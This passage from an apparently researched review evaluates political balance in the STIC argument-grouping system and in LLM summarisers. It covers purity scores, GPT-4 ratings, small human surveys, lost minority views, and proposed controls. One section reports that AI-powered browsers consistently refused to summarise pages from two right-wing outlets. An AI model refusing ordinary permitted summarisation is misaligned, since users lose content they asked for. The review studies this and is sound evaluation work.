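| Research papers, by subject | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
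| Google+ users, by education | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Films, by whether they were blockbusters | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Words, by part of speech | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

At a weight of 0.5, Eva's communities were barely purer than those of an algorithm that didn't use the labels. If argument networks behave the same way, the purity term had little effect in STIC, and any one-sided communities came mostly from the links. This weakens the objection that STIC manufactures one-sided groups but doesn't remove it, because none of the four networks consists of arguments. The purity term can also have a much larger effect. In a Facebook network where each person had two labels instead of one, purity rose from 0.13 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.73 at 0.5.

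Eva also has an option for ordered labels, which suits a scale from left to right. With this option, Eva would add a centre argument to a mostly left-wing community more readily than it would add a right-wing argument. CDlib's documentation doesn't list the option, and in the ordinary version a centre argument lowers a left-wing community's purity as much as a right-wing argument does. The ordinary version is probably better for a tool meant to bring opponents together.

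### A method for finding echo chambers

Purity can also be used to look for echo chambers, which are groups of people who mostly hear their own opinions repeated. When Citraro and Rossetti introduced Eva in 2019, they suggested it could help find them. Most researchers look for echo chambers with existing community-detection algorithms such as Louvain, according to *Revisiting the Objective of Echo Chamber Detection* (2026).

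In *Trends and Topics*, Cau, Morini and Rossetti (2023) applied Eva to Reddit discussions of gun control, discrimination against minorities, and politics from January 2017 to June 2019. A language model classified each user as pro-Trump, anti-Trump or neutral from their posts. The researchers counted a community as an echo chamber if its purity was at least 0.7 and its conductance, a measure of how many of its links lead outside, was at most 0.5.

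A STIC community with seven of its ten arguments from one side would meet the purity threshold. The purity score rises as groups become more one-sided, even though STIC is meant to counter filter bubbles. Saha and colleagues chose it because they want to show where authors agree as well as where they clash, and a display of only mixed groups would hide the agreement. A one-sided group of arguments also differs from an echo chamber of people, because someone can read a left-wing group in STIC and then open a right-wing one, whereas members of an echo chamber rarely meet the other side.

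The threshold of 0.7 can also be misleading. In Cau and colleagues' gun-control network, about 65 per cent of users were anti-Trump on average, so a large group picked at random would have a purity of about 0.65, only slightly below the threshold.

### From a community to the screen

After Eva has determined the communities, STIC thins out their links to make them readable. For each community it builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that still connects every argument. Links between arguments with different labels weigh 0.5 and those between arguments with the same label weigh 1, so the tree keeps links across political lines wherever possible. Saha and colleagues chose these weights to bring out disagreement, and argue that the opposite weights could reinforce one-sided clusters.

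However, the weights can't make Eva's communities more mixed, because the tree is built after the communities are formed. They only change which lines appear on the screen. Suppose a community has nine left-wing arguments and one right-wing argument that is linked to each of them. The tree with the lowest total weight uses exactly those nine links. A reader would see every line join a left-wing argument to the right-wing one in the middle, even though the community is 90 per cent left-wing.

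STIC links two sentences when they share a sub-topic, meaning, phrase or name, so a link between opposing stances doesn't show that the sentences disagree. Saha and colleagues still treat such links as "attack" relations. In the gun-control community they print, the word "Florida" links a sentence about retailers restricting gun sales after a school shooting to one about the pressure that followed the shooting, but neither sentence attacks the other, whatever their labels.

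The system next cuts each community to ten arguments. The STIC-D version drops the arguments with the fewest links, and the STIC-R version drops those with the lowest quality scores. The system then keeps the communities with the highest average quality, up to six per topic on the AllSides data. At most 60 of the 700 or more arguments remain, and they make up less than 1% of the sentences in the gun-control articles.

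Cuts this large could greatly change the political mix, in a direction that's hard to predict. Saha and colleagues don't specify which links the STIC-D filter counts. If it counts all the links in a community, a side with few articles will tend to lose a larger share of its arguments. If it counts only the links in the tree, the lone right-wing argument in the example has nine links and each left-wing argument has one, so the right-wing argument would be the least likely to be removed.

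Finally, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, writes a name for each community. Saha and colleagues gave it four worked examples, all with neutral-sounding names. The climate example is named "Scientific studies regarding climate change". One of its sentences reports the scientific consensus that humans are mainly responsible for warming, and the other three cast doubt on the human role or on climate models. A name like this favours neither side, but it doesn't show that three of the four sentences lean the same way.

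### Scores from GPT-4

Saha and colleagues tested STIC on ten American topics from AllSides, with 200 articles each: education, elections, foreign policy, gun control, healthcare, immigration, national security, politics, the Supreme Court and terrorism. The left's share of the articles ranged from 23 per cent on national security to 46 per cent on elections. They also used four claims from Perspectrum, a dataset built largely from debate websites, with 54 to 60 short articles per claim. Three claims concern nuclear weapons and one concerns social networking sites. Perspectrum labels articles "support" or "undermine", so the tests on these claims provide no evidence about the balance between left, centre and right.

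The three rival systems, AEC, KPA and KPA-GPT, produce lists. AEC groups arguments by the similarity of their embeddings. KPA, a form of key point analysis, selects key points from among the arguments, while KPA-GPT uses ChatGPT to write the key points and match arguments to them. KPA-GPT accepted at most 450 arguments at a time and produced no usable output on education, immigration or national security.

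GPT-4, another OpenAI model, rated each community from 1 to 5 for coherence, informativeness and relevance. The table shows the average scores for two topics.

| System | Elections: coherence | Elections: informativeness | Elections: relevance | Guns: coherence | Guns: informativeness | Guns: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIC-R | 4.03 | 3.96 | 4.34 | 4.56 | 4.58 | 4.97 |
| STIC-D | 2.84 | 3.12 | 3.86 | 3.90 | 4.11 | 4.74 |
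| KPA | 2.27 | 3.51 | 2.99 | 3.70 | 4.21 | 4.64 |
| KPA-GPT | 2.38 | 3.41 | 3.07 | 4.30 | 4.33 | 4.87 |
| AEC | 1.49 | 1.84 | 1.63 | 1.93 | 1.92 | 2.17 |

On each of the ten AllSides topics, one of the two versions of STIC had the highest coherence score. Competing methods occasionally scored highest on the other measures, as KPA did for informativeness on healthcare and KPA-GPT did for relevance on terrorism.

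STIC-R and STIC-D use the same kind of network and the same grouping algorithm but filter out different arguments. On elections, their coherence scores differ by more than a point. The filter evidently affects quality a lot, which makes it more important to know how it affects the political mix. Comparing another method with the better of the two versions on each topic also gives STIC two chances to score higher.

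Saha and colleagues report that many of the differences are statistically significant. But GPT-4 rated each community ten times, and repeated ratings of the same community mainly measure GPT-4's consistency. Each topic has at most six communities, so even 60 ratings provide much less evidence than 60 independent ratings would.

None of the three scores measures balance, and the relevance score may penalise it. Saha and colleagues defined relevance as how well all the arguments "align with and contribute to a specific viewpoint", and told GPT-4 to identify the central political viewpoint first. They added that the arguments' stances shouldn't matter, which is hard to reconcile with the rest. A community with five arguments for background checks and five against has one subject but two viewpoints, so GPT-4 could reasonably give it a lower score. If the gun control communities were mixed, STIC-R's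 score of 4.97 on that topic suggests that any penalty was small. An evaluator could test for a penalty by taking ten left-wing arguments on one sub-topic, replacing five with right-wing arguments of similar quality, and checking whether the relevance score falls.

Saha and colleagues don't report how often each of their seven names for a community's mix occurred, either for STIC or for the methods it was compared with. Without those counts, readers can't tell from the GPT-4 results whether STIC's communities were more balanced than the others.

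### What nine readers thought

The human survey is more relevant to the question. Saha and colleagues recruited 70 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them a seven-question test. They invited the 15 best performers to take the survey, and nine completed it. The participants compared STIC with KPA and KPA-GPT on five topics. Saha and colleagues left out AEC because GPT-4 had scored it poorly, and for each topic they used the version of STIC that had done better.

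One question asked how useful each system's communities were in "bringing out a diversity of viewpoints as well as stances". The scores, again from 1 to 5, were:

| Topic | STIC | KPA | KPA-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gun control | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Healthcare | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Supreme Court | 4.67 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Terrorism | 4 | 4 | 4 |

STIC came first on its own for three topics, tied with KPA-GPT on healthcare, and tied with both KPA and KPA-GPT on terrorism. Its average across the five topics was 4.03, compared with 3.00 for KPA and 2.73 for KPA-GPT.

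This probably reflects something people noticed about STIC's range of viewpoints in particular, rather than just a general preference for STIC. On overall quality, STIC averaged 4.0 and KPA-GPT 3.8, and people preferred KPA-GPT on gun control and terrorism.

The samples are very small, though. All the scores for elections and healthcare are whole numbers, those for gun control and terrorism include halves, and those for the Supreme Court include thirds. That pattern fits one rater each for elections and healthcare, two each for gun control and terrorism, and three for the Supreme Court, which adds up to nine. If so, the widest gap in the table, 4 against 1 on elections, comes from a single rater. Even if each topic's scores are reliable, STIC beat KPA-GPT on three topics and tied on two. If the systems were equally good, STIC would win all three untied topics one time in eight.

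The human raters and GPT-4 also disagreed in places. On gun control, GPT-4 gave STIC-R the highest coherence score, but the raters put KPA first with 4, STIC second with 3.5 and KPA-GPT third with 3. Saha and colleagues attribute STIC's weaker results mainly to the quality model, which sometimes failed to remove irrelevant arguments.

Balance would be hard to isolate even in a larger survey of the same design, because participants could see the labels. Every argument had a colour for left, centre or right, and every community was shown with the name of its mix. Participants could therefore answer the diversity question by glancing at the colours. To the extent that they did, a high score means they saw several colours, which were based on the articles' labels rather than the arguments' own words.

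STIC also looked different from KPA and KPA-GPT, which appeared as lists. It was an interactive network of coloured circles and labelled lines. The lines came from the tree that favours links between opposing sides. People had to hover over a circle to read an argument, so they saw the colours before the text. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the grouping. Saha and colleagues consider the graph part of the invention because it shows readers why two arguments belong together, and including it was reasonable for judging the whole product.

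The headings may have added to the difference. In the printed gun-control outputs, STIC's community has a neutral heading, while KPA-GPT's has a heading in favour of stricter laws. A participant could have rated KPA-GPT lower because of its heading, even if the arguments under it were just as varied as STIC's.

The diversity rating doesn't measure balance, since a participant could fairly give a 4 to a system that includes all three leanings but favours one. Participants also rated each system as a whole, so a high score could mean that each community was varied or that the communities were one-sided but differed from each other.

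Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the survey covered few topics and people, and that a larger one would give stronger evidence. They also list the amount of computation required and the assumption that every argument shares its article's stance. They don't discuss the visible labels or the different displays as limitations.

### Controls that would isolate balance

Saha and colleagues report that STIC takes between fifteen minutes and an hour per topic, so an evaluator could easily collect most of the missing evidence by rerunning it many times under different conditions.

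Shuffling the labels would show how much of the purity comes from politics. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) describe such a test in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*. They divide a network's nodes by label and calculate how many bits it takes to describe the links using that division. Then they shuffle the labels among the nodes many times and count how often a random arrangement describes the links at least as well. Shuffling keeps the network and the share of each label the same but removes any connection between the labels and the links. In a network of friendships at a law firm, random labels did as well as the lawyers' actual law schools about 13 per cent of the time, so there was no clear sign that lawyers befriended others from the same school. Some other attributes described the friendships better than virtually every shuffle did.

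An evaluator of STIC would need to shuffle the labels both after and before the grouping, in separate tests. Shuffling them after the grouping, while keeping the communities fixed, gives the purity expected by chance. Citraro and Rossetti used a test like this in 2020 and found that even Louvain's communities, which are formed without labels, were far purer than chance. Shuffling the labels before the grouping and then rerunning Eva gives the purity that Eva produces from meaningless labels. As an invented example, suppose average purity is 0.55 when the labels are shuffled after the grouping, 0.62 when they are shuffled before it, and 0.70 with the real labels. Chance would then account for 0.55, the algorithm's use of labels for roughly another 0.07, and real political differences between the arguments for the remaining 0.08.

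The evaluator should shuffle whole articles, so that all the arguments from one article still share a label. Shuffling individual arguments would break up the same-article links and underestimate the chance level.

STIC could have worked even if its communities didn't match the political labels. Peel and colleagues warn against treating labels as the correct answer, because a network can have several reasonable divisions. Researchers often judged algorithms by whether they could split a network of political blogs into liberal and conservative halves. Later work found that smaller groups within each half described the network better, and that researchers had missed them partly because the halves matched the labels so well. Arguments about guns could likewise divide sensibly by sub-topic or by side.

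Varying the purity weight would show how much STIC's mixes depend on it. The evaluator would run Eva at weights such as 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, keeping the network, filter and number of communities the same, and report the shares of left, centre and right in every community. If the results at 0 and 0.5 are nearly the same, as in Citraro and Rossetti's four networks, the purity term can be ignored. A further run without the same-article links would remove the other way labels shape the groups.

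A fairer survey would display all three systems the same way, for example as lists with headings written by the same model, and vary their order between participants. Only half the participants would see the political labels. If STIC led only in that half, its advantage would come from the labels. If each person rates two systems and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of one point, about 34 people per condition, a modest number for survey research, would usually be enough to detect a gap of half a point. A separate comparison of STIC as a graph with STIC as a list would measure what the graph adds.

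For the remaining control, an evaluator would calculate the shares of left, centre and right in the source articles, the extracted arguments, the communities before the cuts, and the arguments shown on screen. If the right's share held steady until the quality filter and then dropped, the filter would be the likely cause.

With one topic, the evaluator could detect only a large change in political balance. The right supplies 50.5 per cent of the source articles on gun control, but its share of a random sample of 60 arguments would often differ from that by up to 13 percentage points by chance. Using all ten AllSides topics would provide up to 600 arguments and reduce the margin to about four points, or somewhat more because arguments from the same article share a label. The evaluator would compare each topic with its own source mix before averaging, because the left supplies the most articles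 on elections and the right supplies the most on guns.

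## Do grouping and summarising lose less common views?

Tracking the shares of left, centre and right from the source articles to the screen shows whether a side's share has shrunk, but a side can keep its share and still lose most of its arguments. Suppose four right-wing writers oppose a new gun law for four different reasons: self-defence, the Second Amendment, the burden on rural hunters and distrust of the police. If a system showed none of their arguments, a count of political labels would detect the loss. The count would not detect a problem if the system showed four right-wing arguments that all cited the Second Amendment, even though the other three reasons were missing. It also would not detect that the system had misdescribed the right by reporting that it opposes all gun laws, when these writers opposed only this one.

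Researchers look for these failures by comparing a system's input with its output. Most of these tests cover summarisers. The few tests of argument grouping sort arguments by whether they support or oppose a claim, not by political leaning.

### Key points that few people support

In an early test of grouping, van der Meer and colleagues (2024) examined how well key point analysis, the method behind two of STIC's rivals, handles opinions that few people share. They used three datasets: the standard key point dataset, Perspectrum, and about 200 comments from a citizen consultation on COVID-19 policy. They tested separately how well a system writes key points and how well it matches arguments to key points that people had written.

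Writing key points and matching arguments to them turned out to be quite different skills. On the standard dataset, ChatGPT wrote key points close to the reference ones but scored only 0.17 out of 1 for matching. IBM's Debater, a system built for arguments, scored 0.82 for matching but wrote worse key points.

On the consultation comments, ChatGPT's key points resembled the reference list more when it had not read the comments. Van der Meer and colleagues explain that ChatGPT copied the commenters' style when it could see their words, while the reference points used plainer language. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a list includes more of the rare views, since a list written without reading the comments can include one only by luck.

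The writing test counts every reference key point equally, whether three arguments support it or sixty. The matching test scores pairs of arguments and key points, so common points dominate the score. If 90 of 100 arguments belong to common points and ten to rare ones, a system that matches all 90 but only five of the ten is still right 95 per cent of the time.

The researchers ranked the key points by how many arguments each had, then scored the systems on the least common points first and gradually added more common ones. Most systems did worse on the rare points, mainly in the standard dataset and Perspectrum, and ChatGPT did worse on them in all three collections. The exception was a smaller model trained to place matching arguments close together, which handled rare and common points in Perspectrum about equally well. Its training had included other claims from Perspectrum, which may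 have given it an advantage. The scoring method may also explain part of the drop, since this kind of score tends to fall when true matches make up a smaller share of the pairs.

Rare arguments also differed in wording from common ones. In Perspectrum, 40 per cent of their noun phrases appeared nowhere in the common arguments, and in the consultation 64 per cent did not. Van der Meer and colleagues take this as a sign that rare arguments may hold new insights. But people can give the same reason in different words, and with only 200 comments, any two halves of the consultation would probably share little vocabulary.

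The last test checked whether match scores reflected disagreement among annotators. If annotators dispute whether an argument fits a key point, a system should give that match a middling score. None of the systems did so reliably. The correlation between match scores and annotator agreement never exceeded 0.21 and was close to zero in most cases. Such a system can put an unusual argument under a familiar heading with full confidence, which misdescribes the argument and hides the reason it gives.

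### A flawed answer key

Newer models form better groups, but the evidence for this also casts doubt on the earlier tests. In August 2026, Shi and Cocarascu asked people which arguments expressed the reasoning of each key point in the standard test set. People judged that only 68 per cent of the arguments the dataset assigns to a key point did so, compared with 86 per cent for groups formed by Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba used without special training. People also found repetition in about 5 per cent of the model's key points, compared with nearly half of the dataset's.

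Most published scores measure how closely a system's key points resemble the dataset's. Shi and Cocarascu point out that the dataset's own key points then get a perfect score by definition, and a system with better groups gets a lower one. This problem is probably worst for rare views. Shi and Cocarascu had already found real arguments that fit none of the dataset's key points, and a system that wrote a new key point for one of them would score lower because the dataset has nothing similar.

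The repetitions also make it harder to tell which points are rare. If a dataset splits one popular idea into four key points, each looks less common than the idea is. Some of the points that van der Meer and colleagues treated as rare may therefore have been parts of a common argument.

These results don't show that Qwen3-235B keeps less common reasons. Shi and Cocarascu didn't break them down by how many arguments supported each point, and only one person judged each topic. Their measure of group quality also ignores arguments that a system leaves out, so a model could score well by grouping the easy arguments and dropping the unusual ones.

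Removing repetition can also remove distinct arguments. In one example, the annotator folded "necessary to protect others" into "child vaccination saves lives". Someone who thinks the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others would say that only the first justifies a vaccine mandate. A system that merged the two would score better on avoiding repetition.

Shi and Cocarascu's new benchmark could help test whether systems lose less common views. They drew five random subsets of 30 to 50 arguments from each topic, and people and models together grouped each subset from scratch. An idea may be common in one subset and rare in another, so an evaluator could check whether a system drops the same idea when it is less common.

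### One summary for each side

A summarisation task can require a model to cover both sides. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024) introduces PoliSum, a dataset built from The Flip Side, an American newsletter that collects commentary from left and right on one issue at a time and sums up each side in a sentence. Each of the 907 examples has about ten passages, roughly five per side. A model receives the passages mixed together, without labels, and has to write one sentence on what the left thinks and one on what the right thinks. The target balance is equal space for left and right, with none for the centre.

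The model therefore has to identify which passages belong to which side. The better models could do this. GPT-4o, for example, drew mainly on left-wing passages for its left summary and on right-wing passages for its right summary. Three weaker models (two versions of Google's T5 and the small Mistral model) drew about equally on both sides for each summary. Such a model can write one neat sentence headed "the left" and another headed "the right" that mix up the two sides' views.

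Six political science students then rated 80 summaries per system, with two students rating each one. They judged whether a summary had the right stance, the right target and the right strength of feeling, whether it showed how far the passages agreed, and whether the passages supported its reasoning. GPT-4o got the highest average score on all five criteria. Its lowest score was 2.9 for reasoning, compared with 3.2 to 3.5 on the other four. The newsletter's human-written summaries got 1.8 for reasoning, perhaps because they were half as long. For example, "The right applauds Barrett's confirmation" accurately describes the reaction to Amy Coney Barrett's appointment to the Supreme Court but gives no reason for it.

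Deas and McKeown also traced which passages the models used. All the models took most from the first passage and less from later ones, so a reason could be left out because it appeared late in the input. They also took less from the passages with the most and the least emotive language, as human editors did to a smaller degree. Summaries may therefore leave out the reasons given by a side's angriest writers.

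Automatic scores were little help in judging single summaries, as their correlations with the students' ratings ranged from −0.10 to 0.09. Some may also be politically biased. AlignScore, a model that checks whether a text agrees with its source, rated right-wing summaries as more faithful for every language model tested. For one pair of summaries about the former attorney general William Barr, it gave the left-wing summary 0.8 out of 100 and the right-wing one 94.4, although Deas and McKeown found no noticeable errors in either. An evaluator who relied on AlignScore would conclude that the system misrepresents the left.

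Counting the reasons a summary keeps is a more direct way to measure what it loses. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025), annotators marked the key points in each side's passages and then looked for them in the summary. Coverage is the share of a side's points that the summary includes, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's points that come from that side. A summary can score well on one and badly on the other, so reporting both distinguishes leaving out a side's reasons from misdescribing its views.

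With a plain instruction, the small model Llama-3.1-8B included 1.3 of a side's points on average and left out 3.1. Some loss is unavoidable in a text this short. But the model also added an average of 0.8 points that were not in the side's passages, which is more than a third of the points a reader would attribute to the left or the right.

Ri and colleagues also tested the automatic scores on 370 summaries with known errors, such as a point borrowed from the opposing side or turned into its opposite. A language model asked to rate coverage did well, with a correlation of 0.71. AlignScore was among the best for faithfulness, at 0.65. That figure combines left and right, so it doesn't show whether AlignScore treats them alike. An evaluator should still compare AlignScore with human judgements for each side.

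### Whether a default summary leans

Other experiments test whether a single summary favours one political side. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) uses a collection of 20,344 American news articles on abortion, gun control, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models summarised every article three times, once with no political instruction, once to suit Democrats and once to suit Republicans.

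The researchers then trained software to tell the default summaries from the Democratic ones, and separate software to tell them from the Republican ones. The index is the difference in accuracy:

index = accuracy (Democratic or default) − accuracy (Republican or default)

A negative index means the default was harder to distinguish from the Democratic version, so presumably closer to it. The average was −2.8 percentage points, and gun control had the largest average gap, at −3.6. The most extreme result was −9.5, for Google's PaLM 2 on gun control. Vicuna, a small open model, leaned slightly the other way on that topic, at +1.3.

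These gaps are small. The software picked out the right version about 55 per cent of the time for Democratic summaries and 58 per cent for Republican ones, where guessing would give 50. The reference mix is also odd, because neutrality here means being equally far from two texts that the same model wrote. If a model writes a caricature of a Republican summary and a milder Democratic one, an even-handed default will be further from the Republican one. The index also doesn't take the article into account. A faithful summary of a left-leaning article should resemble the Democratic version, and Vijay and colleagues gathered their articles through Google News without balancing them by leaning. The study is better evidence that models change their wording for different audiences than that their summaries distort what they read. The four models also all date from 2023.

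For *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) gathered 742 articles on 181 news events, each covered by left, centre and right outlets. They had 13 open models summarise each event. In one test, they gave the models equal numbers of articles from each side, then used software to label the summaries.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal input | 33% | 33% | 33% |
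| Gemma 3, 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% |

The centre's share fell in all 13 models, to between 4 and 22 per cent. If this result is correct, it is the clearest case of a side nearly disappearing when the input was balanced. Most of these models favoured the right, which contradicts the impression left by the 2024 study.

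The study's labels for the summaries are open to serious doubt. They come from a version of BERT trained on the AllSides articles of Baly and colleagues, whose own BERT model relied largely on recognising outlets, and a summary has no outlet's style to recognise. The source articles are labelled differently, by their outlets' ratings. Running the same software on those articles would show how much of the loss is real. If it classified only 10 per cent of the centre outlets' sentences as centrist, a summary that copied them word for word would seem to have lost most of the centrist views.

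Huang and colleagues use two reference mixes. One score measures the gap between the most and least represented sides, which is zero at equal thirds, and another measures the distance from the mix of the source articles. No family of models did well on everything, and the largest model in a family was often not the fairest. Unlike Deas and McKeown, they found that the order of the articles had no significant effect. The tasks differ enough to explain this, because a summary of several hundred words has room for every article and a single sentence does not.

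### Softer summaries in AI browsers

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger study that tested products people use. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet summarised 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. Each summary covers one article, so there is no mix of sides to preserve. The study's standard is neutrality, so a summary counts as better than its article if it leans less.

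On average, the article fully supported 83 per cent of the sentences in its summary and contradicted 2.5 per cent. It neither confirmed nor ruled out the rest, much of which was loose wording or added background. Edge's summaries were the most accurate at 88 per cent and Chrome's the least at 77 per cent. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's political leaning, differing by no more than about a percentage point between left, centre and right within each browser.

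That is good evidence that these tools don't misstate one side more than the other. It isn't evidence about omissions, because the researchers checked only the sentences in the summary, and a summary that dropped an article's best argument could still be accurate.

The summaries were also milder than the articles. About 28 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, while 95 per cent of neutral articles stayed neutral. Xia and colleagues think this could be beneficial, since angry and partisan news can deepen hostility and drive readers away, but they add that tone also conveys how urgent or important something is. If a system is supposed to show each side's case, softening that case misdescribes it. A summary that says people have "concerns" doesn't represent the view of someone who believes that abortion is killing, or that women will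 die because of a ban.

The browsers softened 41 per cent of pro-Republican articles but only 23 per cent of anti-Republican ones. For Democrats the figures were nearly equal, at 35 and 33 per cent. The sample had 835 pro-Republican and 4,203 anti-Republican articles, a ratio of about one to five. Without the softened articles, about 490 and 3,250 remain, a ratio of one to 6.6. For Democrats the ratio changes only from one to 2.8 to one to 2.9. These calculations leave out the few neutral articles whose summaries took on a stance, but they show how a browser can change the mix of views a regular reader sees without introducing an error into any one summary.

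Xia and colleagues think the gap may arise because writers express favourable and hostile views of Republicans in different ways. This is plausible, since praise in a single adjective is easier to drop than criticism that is the subject of the story. Measurement error could also contribute. GPT-5.2 labelled the stances, and in a check of 100 texts it agreed with a human annotator 92 per cent of the time on stance towards Democrats but 82 per cent on stance towards Republicans.

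The researchers had planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two outlets well to the right, but dropped them because the browsers consistently refused to summarise their pages. A reader who relied on these summaries would get nothing from either outlet, and this loss doesn't appear in the results because the study covered only completed summaries.

### Minority opinions in public consultations

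Governments that consult the public face the same problem, with thousands of answers and usually no political labels. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 people's ratings of how well a summary captured their own opinion, and tested it on the ratings of another 900.

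The reference standard is that each person should find their view in the summary to the same degree. This doesn't require equal or proportional space. A summary could give the majority view four sentences and a minority view one, and still meet the standard if everyone found their own view equally well represented.

The researchers gathered 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and identified minority opinions in two ways. First they asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Then they used software to find the opinions that differed most in meaning even from the opinions most similar to them. For tariffs they ran that search separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided, so it found people who took a common side for an uncommon reason, such as a respondent who thought tariffs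 were useful because they restart conversations about race.

| Minority | Tariffs: gap | AI: gap |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their view was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions with an unusual meaning | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |
| Random selection, as a control | 0.001 to 0.002 across both questions | |

The gap is how much lower the minority's opinions scored than everyone else's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gaps are small, but so is the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models, which is less than 0.1. The random selection shows that the minority groups' small size did not cause the gaps. The two minorities hardly overlapped, so a developer who fixed the problem for one could easily leave it unfixed for the other.

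The control doesn't rule out a fault in the scoring model, whose ratings correlated at about 0.48 with people's. Many people who called their view unusual had written something hesitant, such as that they weren't sure and wanted more data. The scoring model might rate any summary as a poor match for opinions this vague, or for odd ones like the one linking tariffs to race. A stronger test would be to write a summary that plainly includes these opinions and see whether their scores rise to the level of the rest.

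*DOCKET* (2026) suggests which reasons are most at risk of being lost. American agencies must invite public comment on proposed rules, and respondents raise different concerns: companies write about costs, unions about safety, law firms about the limits of the agency's authority. When language models wrote the comments instead, 60 per cent of their claims were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's, and claims from personal experience fell to 0.8 per cent. The paper predicts that summarisers will drift towards procedure in the same way. However, it tested models that write comments, and a summariser working from real comments has less freedom to choose which concerns to include.

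Some systems deliberately leave minority views out of their conclusions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instructs a model to label each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, and to write a consensus that agrees if more than half of the opinions do. The model must still include arguments from everyone, so if 60 people in 100 support a measure, the reasons given by the other 40 appear in a text that concludes against them. This is a reasonable way to report a vote but doesn't show a debate well, and a test designed for one of these purposes would fail a system built for the other.

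### Which tests catch which failure

No single test covers all three failures, mostly because a test designed to detect one prevents another from occurring. For example, asking for a sentence on each side guarantees that both appear, so the test can't show whether the system would otherwise have left one out.

| Test | Reference mix | Missing side | Lost reasons | Misdescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
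| van der Meer and colleagues: rare key points | Each key point counts equally when a system writes them | No | Yes | Partly, as wrong matches |
| Shi and Cocarascu: regrouping by people | Each idea in proportion to its arguments | No | Partly | Yes, as wrong matches |
| Deas and McKeown: student ratings | One sentence per side | No | Weakly | Yes |
| Ri and colleagues: counting points | All of one side's points | No | Yes | Yes |
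| Vijay and colleagues: default summaries | Equally far from both parties' versions | No | No | Only a general tilt |
| Huang and colleagues: balanced input | Equal shares, and source shares | Yes, if the labels hold | Partly, as missing names | Partly, as changed tone towards names |
| Xia and colleagues: browsers | Neutral wording | Only as refusals | No | Yes |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*: minority scores | Everyone equally recognisable | Partly | Yes | Can't tell it from omission |

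A grouping system that prints original sentences is less likely to misdescribe an argument than a summariser, because it uses the writer's own words, though it can still do so through the heading or the choice of group. It is more likely to leave out reasons. A summariser can fit three reasons into a sentence, while a display with ten places uses one for each argument, even when the arguments repeat each other. The method of Ri and colleagues would be the easiest to adapt to grouping systems. People would list each side's reasons in the source articles, then tick off the ones that appear on the screen.

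### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be fair. Huang and colleagues tried four prompts that did this, ranging from a plain request to detailed steps for representing several viewpoints. The detailed steps improved political balance most consistently. But in all three model families, the prompts led to summaries that mentioned a smaller share of the people, places and organisations in the articles, so the improved balance seems to have come partly from saying less. Telling the models each publisher's political leaning generally made the summaries worse, and no prompt did much to change how favourably a summary treated the people it named.

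In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) had models count how many of 30 political tweets came from each side, then write a summary with the same proportions. The reference mix was therefore that of the input, which was split evenly or 75 to 25. The benefit depended on the model. On one measure of the gap between input and output, where lower is better, counting cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 30.8 to 27.3 but raised that of the small Llama 3 model from 28.0 to 33.9. A model that counts badly may match its summary to the wrong proportions. All four of the study's measures concern proportions, so they can't show whether accuracy suffered. Counting the tweets from each side also doesn't help preserve the variety of reasons within each.

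Choosing among several drafts has worked better. Ri and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write nine summaries of each side and used a second model to pick the one with the best coverage and faithfulness. They then trained Llama to prefer the kind of summary the second model picked.

| Method | Points included | Points left out | Points not in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
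| Model revises its own draft | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Best of nine drafts | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on the winning drafts | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

The model trained by Ri and colleagues included more of a side's points and invented fewer, but it still left out about three points for every two it kept. Both training a model and writing nine drafts of every summary take extra computing time. The choice of judge also matters. When Huang and colleagues let the largest model in each family pick the fairest summary, Llama's balance improved, Qwen's stayed about the same, and Gemma's got worse on most measures.

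## How readers of different politics judge balance

Readers on the left and right often disagree about whether a text is balanced, so a panel's verdict depends partly on who sits on it. Choosing the judge is therefore a problem whether the judge is a language model or a group of people.

### Ten thousand Americans rate 24 models

The largest study of this kind tested chatbot answers rather than groups of arguments. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). The topics included gun control, the death penalty and school vouchers, and the team added some questions that participants said they would ask a chatbot. In all, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, or 18 each, according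 to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

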